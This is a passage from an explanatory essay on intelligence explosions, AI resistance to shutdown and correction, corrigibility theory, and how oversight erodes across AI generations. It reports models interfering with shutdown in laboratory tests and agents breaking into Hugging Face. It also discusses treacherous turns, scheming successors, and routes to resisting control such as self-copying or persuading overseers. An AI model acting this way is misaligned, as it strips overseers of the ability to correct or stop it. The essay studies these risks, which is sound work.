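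The best reply is that researchers may learn to do without large experiments. Developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and millions of automated researchers might make these predictions much better. Chan and colleagues reasonably say that nobody has the data to settle this.

Progress could also become very fast despite a compute bottleneck. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) works out one case in which compute and labour are moderately hard to substitute, with σ at about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. The people overseeing the work would see a year's progress every twelve days, which is an explosion by any ordinary standard, though not by an economist's, because growth could not keep accelerating. A shortage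 of compute would help them only if it took effect early, as it would if σ were close to zero.

### Data and stubborn tasks

AI models have learned much of what they know from internet data. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of this data will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have found a partial substitute. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the successful attempts. This method suits AI research fairly well because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it runs faster. In biology, feedback from the real world is often slower, less reliable and more expensive.

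A shortage of data might therefore make progress lopsided without stopping it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so an AI system could become extraordinarily good at optimising software while improving only slowly at running a business or advising a patient. Such a system would have less influence over the world than a general superintelligence, but it could still do harm, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed little beyond skill with software.

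Tasks that AI cannot do are a related obstacle. Suppose AI systems finish nine-tenths of a research project instantly, while people do the last tenth at their old pace. The project goes only ten times faster, and better AI systems can speed it up further only by taking over some of the remaining work.

Tadepalli's model of this problem distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the company gains little because it spreads the same compute over more tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, so Tadepalli calculates a separate value of r for each.

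The share of tasks that AI can do is hard to measure. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the system completes half of the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Given how task lengths vary in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

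The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed 1, but efficiency only barely does. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. The more likely obstacle is therefore that automated labour gets cheaper too slowly, rather than that it can't do enough of the tasks.

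That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that length is the only measure of difficulty, so a system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But a good researcher may need only a few minutes to see that a project isn't worth pursuing, and a system that can manage a week of programming might still get this wrong. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments. The model is good evidence that routine work will not slow progress for long, but much weaker evidence about judgement.

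Cunningham and colleagues add that progress may come in spurts. AI systems will improve some parts of the training process much faster than others, and the easy parts may have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. A developer might see a burst of rapid gains and then find that the slower parts limit further progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls self-improvement with such frictions "lossy self-improvement".

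### The time between rounds

A large training run can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling of software quality takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Doublings can come faster than training runs because one run can bring several doublings at once, and developers can keep improving a model after the main run. But the equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next one, while in practice an improvement often can't help until a new model is ready.

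Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that more efficient algorithms would also shorten training runs and experiments. That is true, but a developer can use an efficiency gain to train the same model faster or to train a better model in the same time, and cannot get the full benefit of both. Companies that compete on quality may often prefer the better model.

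*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) works out how such delays affect the mathematics of the feedback loop. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time taken by one trip round the loop the "generation time" and compares the process to a microphone near a loudspeaker. The sound grows louder in steps, because it has to travel from the speaker back to the microphone before it can be amplified again. Those steps are so short that people hear a continuous howl, but in AI development they may last months.

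When r is above 1 in the continuous equation, software quality reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this cannot happen if each round takes some minimum time, however much each round achieves, because only finitely many rounds fit into a finite period and each adds a finite amount. Quality could reach infinity only if the rounds shortened fast enough for infinitely many to fit. Even a small fixed gain from each round would then be enough, so the length of the rounds matters more than the size of the gains.

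Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, as when an agent rewrites the software that guides its own work, but these affect a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements quickly. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. Ord therefore expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens generation times, settle at a new and much faster percentage rate when they can get no shorter, and finally level off as the technology approaches its limits.

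This result offers limited reassurance, because it rules out only infinite AI capability, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects. Even a constant speed-up would be dangerous. If automation made AI research ten times faster and never accelerated it again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the growth premise more generally. The hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. Few things grow like that for long, so Thorstad asks for unusually strong evidence and finds that supporters have not supplied it. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that speeding up most parts of a process leaves a bottleneck in another part, and that physical resources run short.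 He also argues that intelligence tends to grow more slowly than what produces it. For example, computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly.

Thorstad criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 2010 that more intelligent systems would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. In the growth equation, this is close to assuming that r is at least 1. Thorstad is right that nobody can establish this by reflection, because it is an empirical question. The estimates made since then fall on both sides of 1.

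The argument from chess is weaker. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. They measure the odds of beating an opponent on a scale that turns exponential improvement into a straight line, so the same history can be described as linear or exponential. But if there is no natural unit of intelligence, confident supporters also cannot easily say that intelligence itself is accelerating. The A in most of these models measures computational efficiency, and Ord observes that the explosion in them is in the supply of labour. Ho and Whitfill similarly say that infinite copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

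Thorstad's scepticism is strongest against the claim that self-improvement will continue until it produces something unimaginably intelligent. The case for keeping control rests on a much weaker claim. Nine doublings, or a tenfold speed-up lasting two years, would fall well short of the sustained growth that Thorstad doubts but could still overwhelm the people who have to check each new system.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

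The values of r describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the feedback is now, while people still do part of the work. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is far stricter than Chan and colleagues' use of the term.)

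Their test follows a small improvement once around the loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. If a 1% improvement comes back as more than 1%, the process accelerates by itself. In symbols, the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

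They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and on this scale the last quantity is about 6.5. The middle quantity must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher on the index must make research at least 15% or so more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

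The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though they think the gain per point is rising.

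This result is fragile, as they admit. Their survey of the evidence includes an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year, not threefold. With that number and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, which the 9% exceeds. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would push the threshold up again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had increased a hundredfold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but we cannot yet tell from it with any confidence which side of the threshold the companies are on.

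In a note for METR (2026), two economists who worked on the paper say that bottlenecks might make an acceleration fizzle out, but the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. They "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The companies hold most of the missing figures, including how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. This is one reason Chan and colleagues want compulsory reporting.

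Even complete figures might not give much warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold that depends on the balance between feedback and the growing difficulty of research, not on any particular level of intelligence. A company could therefore cross it with a model that seemed only slightly better than the last. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot prove whether growth will keep accelerating, because that depends on returns nobody has observed yet. People who want proof before they prepare may not get it from measurements in time.

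### Speed without loss of control

The growth equation does not describe what AI systems pursue or whether anyone can stop them, so even a very rapid acceleration would not by itself mean that humans had lost control.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that to cause a sudden catastrophe, a superintelligent system would also need to have the right knowledge or acquire it quickly, turn that knowledge into power over things in the world, and then misuse that power. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, thinks physical experiments would slow the system down. In Luuk's simulations, an intelligent agent wastes fewer tests on bad ideas, but each test takes just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available test needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

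The result depends largely on the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test, which is reasonable for growing cells but less so for running code. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker for purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, so slow experiments might delay a superintelligence's work in biology or new materials but do little to delay its development.

Speed still makes control harder. Ord expects faster AI research to outpace safety research, deliberation within companies and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable ones. Suppose a company's safety committee meets once a month to decide whether to use a new system. It would meet 120 times during a decade of progress at today's pace, but only twelve times if the same progress came ten times faster. A bad decision would be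 much less dangerous if the committee could reverse it at the next meeting, which depends partly on how the system responds to an attempt to correct it.

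## Resistance to correction: why a capable system might not accept being stopped

A committee can reverse its decision to approve a system only if people can still switch off or retrain that system. They can do this with ordinary software because it has no plans that a shutdown would disrupt. More capable systems might have a reason to resist correction and be good enough at resisting to succeed. Most of the theory is about why a system would resist.

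### The motive

The argument assumes that a capable AI system pursues goals, meaning that it predicts what its actions will lead to and picks the ones that bring about some result. It also assumes that certain intermediate steps help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, listed protecting one's goals from modification, protecting oneself from harm, and acquiring resources. If someone switches off a system whose goal is to make a company's training code run faster, or gives it a different goal, the code stays slow. More computers would let the system test more changes. This reasoning applies even if the system doesn't value its own existence.

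The last premise is that the system is misaligned. Developers would want to correct it for that reason, but correction would set back the system's current goal, so the system has a reason to avoid it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the claim about intermediate steps the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't count on a very intelligent system to notice that its goal is bad and drop it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) add that the incentive to resist correction remains even if the system understands that its programmers meant to give it another goal. It might then behave as they intended only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction, a change Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Good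 behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about a system that could plan this.

The best-known objection is that this worry projects animal instincts onto machines. The machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals have a drive to survive because they evolved, and that AI systems will have none unless somebody builds it in. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already argued that a system needs no such instinct to resist being switched off. It cites co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine can't complete its task once it is switched off.

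That answer works well for systems that plan towards a result, though how much it explains depends on the goal. *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own intelligence would just delay the delivery. Such a system has a reason to avoid being switched off before it delivers the milk, but no reason to seek power.

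A system would also not necessarily do everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a philosopher who could use money for many goals but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. Showing that power helps with most goals does not show that most agents will pursue it, and still less that they will pursue it until humanity is permanently disempowered. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

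Thorstad is right that Bostrom's thesis conflates these claims. But the case for keeping control does not depend on a system wanting to dominate the world. A person who would never rob a bank might still hide from someone who planned to rewrite their values. Supporters still face a difficulty, because a system with only a mild preference for continuing might also resist only mildly, and people could then overcome it. A permanent loss of control requires either a strong motive or a very large advantage in ability.

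### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to replace informal examples with proofs. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward. They define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

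POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent collects starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can no longer affect it. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. E is the average over reward functions.

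Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. Having more options increases an agent's power. An agent that can move between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

The main results show that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Here, "most" means most of the ways to shuffle any given reward function's rewards among the states. If an agent could end up in any of a thousand states, one of them "off", and all the rewards differ, only one shuffle in a thousand gives "off" the highest reward. In all the others, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost stays on a single "game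 over" screen, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorems prove much less than the paper's title may suggest. Counting shuffles shows what is common among all possible reward functions, but developers do not pick a reward function at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it may still be hard to specify one that gives no bad incentives. The theorems also apply only to optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Power in their sense is the ability to achieve goals, so an agent could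 seek it for a good purpose, such as saving whales.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces the requirement of optimality with the requirement that a system be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If many more outcomes are open to a system that keeps running than to one that is off, then most settings lead to outcomes in which it keeps running. The result covers agents that learn from experience as well as perfect planners. However, it is about the share of possible settings and does not predict which of them training will produce.

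Thorstad objects to counting states. In his example, developers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. Either developers can solve the shutdown problem by building Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same. The second is surely correct, so the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

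So the theorems are weak as predictions. They are more useful as a warning about defaults, because they show that a reward function can favour avoiding shutdown even if nobody designed it to reward survival.

### Random desires

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking what Sia is likely to choose. If there are only two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more options or several steps, Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards choices that allow more choices later, and towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

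An option that leads to more choices later can also risk death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, the same choice comes up again. Playing leads to more later choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. Gallow has also told critics that two of the biases conflict when a plan involves seeking power. There are more such plans, but they tend to leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which effect is stronger. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

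The bias towards keeping one's desires is less comforting. Suppose Sia will choose between *a* and *b*, and someone offers to change Sia's desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. If Sia accepts, the outcome is *a* with new desires. If Sia refuses, it keeps its old desires and can choose whichever of *a* or *b* it prefers. When each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia refuses two times out of three. Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires. His argument therefore greatly weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default, but has much less force against the claim that a system might resist correction.

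*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals. Rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't violate that requirement. This may well be right about rationality, but developers need to know what a system will do, and a system that ranks plans by its present goal may resist a change of goal even if rationality doesn't require it to.

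Real systems do not get their desires at random. Training could make them more or less willing than Sia to accept correction. Gallow concludes that the question needs careful empirical work.

### Trained models

Today's models don't look much like single-minded maximisers. They pick up a mixture of habits, values and roles from the human writing in their training data. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Some systems have learned the wrong goal, such as an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but kept collecting keys instead. But many of these systems were very simple, and Thorstad doubts that a model that knows a lot about human affairs would make the same kind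 of mistake on a catastrophic scale.

This is a strong reply to the picture of an AI that takes every instruction literally, but a weaker one to the possibility that a model knows what people want and does something else. A model that can explain in conversation why a plan is wrong may still not give the plan up halfway through a long task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why they shouldn't. A system that isn't a maximiser can also resist being stopped if, in some situation, it gives finishing the task more weight than obeying. Developers reward models for finishing long tasks, so they may be unintentionally strengthening that tendency.

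In laboratory tests since 2025, some models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, while others have complied, and the wording of the instructions has often made a large difference. These tests show that models can interfere with a shutdown without being deliberately trained to. They don't show that models care about survival, since a model may simply have given the wrong instruction priority. Contrived scenarios are also a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. Why a system keeps running may not matter much to an operator who needs to stop it.

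### Corrigibility

If resistance could arise by default, the obvious remedy is to build systems that accept correction. Soares and colleagues call such a system corrigible and give four conditions. It must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

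Soares and colleagues argue that adding a penalty for deception isn't enough, because the system would still gain by misleading people and so would search for ways of doing it that the penalty didn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want a system with no incentive to resist correction.

To see how hard that is, they studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent pursues its ordinary task until someone presses the button, and then it gets a reward for shutting down. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 from its ordinary task. If shutting down is worth only 2, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it has a reason to get people to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The two values have to match and keep matching as the agent's prospects change.

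Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way of keeping them equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a correction whenever someone presses the button:

correction = (expected value if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutting down)

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press. It will also shut down when told to, but two faults remain.

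One fault is that the agent can gain by pressing the button when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10. The correction is based on the cases where the button isn't pressed, so the agent now expects 10 however the coin lands. In a more serious setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever one failed.

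The other fault matters more for self-improving AI, because an agent with this fault would accept its own shutdown and still build a successor that didn't. For example, an agent might write software to control heavy machinery on a building site, where making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little extra effort. The agent won't make that effort, however small, no matter how bad it would be if the machines failed to stop, because the correction compensates it for whatever it loses by shutting down badly.

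In 2015, Soares and colleagues left open the problem of how to build a system that accepts being shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down, so that a system that works out how to escape control would switch itself off. The danger is that a system that cannot shut itself down might frighten people into doing it. The paper argues that this risk is manageable. That may be true for weak systems, but it seems a strange incentive to rely on for very capable ones.

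### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to give the system itself a reason to defer to humans. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which:

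| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 6 because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to defer as the value of deferring minus the value of its next best option, which here is 6 − 0 = 6. They prove that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

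Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting yields 10, and so does deferring to a human who always decides correctly, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. If the human wrongly stops the action one time in ten, deferring yields only 9 on average, and the robot does better by bypassing the human.

The same thing can happen without complete certainty. In the original example, if the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 14e, which stays above zero until the human is wrong about 43% of the time. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the robot does better not to consult a human who errs one time in ten.

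People would sometimes want a system to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a system far more capable than its operators might come to see them much as it would a toddler. As it learned more about what they wanted, it would become less uncertain while they kept making mistakes, so it would have less reason to defer to them. That would do little harm if its confidence were justified, but the off switch is there for cases where it isn't.

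Uncertainty also has to be about the right thing. Soares and colleagues describe a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can correct it by saying they are unhappy. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and find out by experiment, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. More generally, the theorem gives a misaligned system no reason to defer, because it assumes the robot in the off-switch game is already trying to do what is best for the human.

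*The Oversight Game* extends the game to many steps and drops the uncertainty. The AI learns from its rewards when to act alone and when to ask, so developers can encourage deference by shaping those rewards. This is closer to how companies train models today, but it makes deference depend on training. Developers still need to know whether a system that asks permission in familiar situations will also ask in a new one where asking might end its work.

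### Whether resistance could succeed

A motive to resist being stopped matters only if the system can act on it. Armstrong imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thinks this step would add only slight difficulty for an extremely intelligent system.

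The argument for that view depends on particular skills. A better planner could foresee a shutdown and act before people suspected anything. A more persuasive system could convince the person in charge of shutting it down that everything was fine, or that stopping now would be a disaster. A system skilled with computers could disable the shutdown code, write new agents without it, or copy itself elsewhere. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) notes that a system could protect itself by spreading its copies over a wide area, so that losing any one would matter less.

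Countermeasures also tend to cover only the routes that people have thought of. Soares and colleagues mention a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm had almost no intelligence, but it searched more widely than its designers had expected. A capable planner could search much more widely than that.

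In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible even in theory, because it would require simulating a program that can run any other program, on input as complex as the world. The obstacle is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If we add a harmful instruction to the end of any harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original finishes. A perfect test for harm would therefore also tell us which programs finish, so no such test can exist.

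The proof is sound, but it rules out only a test that works for every possible program, and that limit applies to spreadsheets as well as to superintelligence. We can still check particular programs, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. Engineers who need certainty can write software in a restricted form that lets them prove what it will do, and refuse to run anything they can't verify. This rule would reject many safe programs but need never accept a dangerous one. An operator can also stop a program after an hour without knowing what it would have done in the second hour.

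So the result does not show that people can't contain a real AI system. The practical obstacle is that nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave, and that would be just as serious without Turing's theorem.

The remaining objection is that intelligence does not guarantee power. Clever people often take orders from less clever ones. An AI system needs chips and electricity that other people own, and its opponents would have their own computers, including other AI systems. This is a serious objection to anyone who assumes that a superintelligent system would automatically win. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off an advanced system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, at Go. But Go players start in equal positions and neither may end the game by force, while the owner of a data centre starts with nearly all the physical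 advantages.

Supporters can reply that an AI system doesn't have to seize access that companies have already given it. A system that also controlled who had access, wrote the reports its overseers relied on and ran in several places at once would be much harder to contain. The objection is strongest against a system that runs in one place under close watch, and much weaker once copies are running in a dozen countries and no single owner can cut the power to all of them.

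## Control from one generation to the next

A developer that controls its current model may still lose control of the successor, which the current model helps to train, test and vouch for. If nobody catches a serious fault in the successor, that faulty model then helps to train, test and vouch for the next one. People keep control across generations only if they catch the serious faults in each one, or can still go back and repair those they missed.

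Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a simple version of the chain. Agent N and human researchers gather evidence on whether Agent N+1 is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the evidence looks good enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work, and its tasks include gathering evidence about Agent N+2. People start with one agent they have reason to trust, and hope to extend that trust step by step to systems far more capable than themselves. When they assess each agent, they must therefore also estimate whether people will be able to judge the research it produces about its successor.

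### How supervision thins

In the scenario Bowkis and colleagues describe, AI agents at first run experiments and search for misbehaviour, while people choose the targets and interpret the results. Later the agents propose research directions, invent the measures of success and assemble the safety evidence. People then act rather like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders. This can happen without anyone deciding to give up control, because each handover saves time and looks reasonable by itself.

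As Anthropic's models wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, so automation can improve supervision as well as weaken it. The difficulty is that a version of Claude is reviewing code written mostly by versions of Claude.

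One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks are weak evidence about the company as a whole, but they fit Chan and colleagues' warning about lost expertise. The loss would probably get worse with time, since new staff may never have done the work themselves.

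Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that human feedback may also no longer give a model enough information to improve once the model nears human ability in a field. The same limit affects supervision, because someone who cannot tell which of two answers is better cannot tell which of two models gives better answers.

People who must approve Agent N+2 then defer to the advice of Agent N+1. Unlike the judge in Conitzer's bail example, they have no experience of similar cases to fall back on. They also approved Agent N+1 on the advice of Agent N, so they have little basis for suddenly rejecting this kind of advice.

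People constantly rely on things they can't check. Airline passengers, for example, rely on engineers who understand the aircraft and on a long record of flights by the same type. A new generation of AI has no such record at its new level of ability, and even its engineers may not understand it. Developers could slow this loss of understanding by having people keep doing some of the work, or by regularly testing whether their staff still understand the research.

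### What people would be supervising

How much supervision could survive also depends on what self-improvement produces, and even people who worry about it imagine very different outcomes. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that, leaving aside the possibility that the process fizzles out, the members had three levels of outcome in mind.

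The mildest possibility is a much more capable version of today's AI. It breaks into computer systems and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through existing connections. Better cybersecurity would be sensible preparation.

At the next level, AI acts directly in the physical world, perhaps by running factories whose robots build more factories. It still reasons in terms people can understand, so people could follow its plans but might have trouble stopping them.

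In the most extreme outcome, the AI thinks about the world in a way that people cannot understand. Even if it sincerely wanted their guidance, they could not offer anything useful. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show that it would rather have dinner than go to the park, but that does not help with the decision. Human approval would then be meaningless. People would depend on whatever they had decided during earlier generations of AI that they still understood, and they might not notice which generation was the last of these.

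Nobody knows whether AI could go that far beyond us, and there is no good evidence either way. Some people believe that human intelligence is universal, so that we can eventually understand anything, if slowly. Conitzer is not so sure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what we can grasp intuitively. He notes that Anthropic seems to expect something milder. It writes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. Conitzer does not know how one would argue that one level is likelier than another. But the case for keeping control does not depend on the extreme outcome, because when there is too much work, people can lose track of it even if they could understand it.

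### How small lapses add up

Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of producing a successor with a serious fault that nobody finds and corrects. Suppose also that these faults arise independently and persist through later generations. The chance that the chain is still sound after *n* generations is 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% after 20 generations and 61% after 50. If additional checks catch and correct nine in ten of these faults, the risk per generation falls to 0.1%, and the chance that the chain is sound after 50 generations rises to 95%.

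Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published the same kind of calculation. According to The Decoder, he worked out that a 99.9% accurate alignment technique would drop to roughly 95% accuracy after 50 generations and around 60% after 500.

These sums show that a failure rate that might be tolerable for one product can be far too high for a long chain. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the real rate. Fifty generations is also a lot, since the worked example from Chan and colleagues covers only nine doublings of software quality. If each doubling were one generation, a 1% risk per generation would leave 91% of chains sound.

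The risk may also change from one generation to the next. Chan and colleagues report that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, which suggests that the risk could rise. If it started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total risk would never exceed 2%, however long the chain became. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure based on a similar idea, called SGM, which divides a limited allowance for mistaken approvals among successive updates. SGM works only if the tests used to approve updates measure the right thing.

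Lapses may not be independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer's whole method is fatally flawed, and that otherwise it never fails. Then a chain of any length has a 99% chance of staying sound. The danger might therefore depend more on the initial choice of method than on the number of generations.

### Shared blind spots

The improvement from 61% to 95% assumed that the checks catch nine in ten of whatever lapses occur. That is doubtful if the checker is a copy of the builder, or learned from the same data, because it will tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all lapses fall in a blind spot that builder and checker share, and the checker catches nine in ten of the rest:

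| Checks in each generation | Risk of an uncaught lapse | Chains sound after 20 generations | Chains sound after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 82% | 61% |
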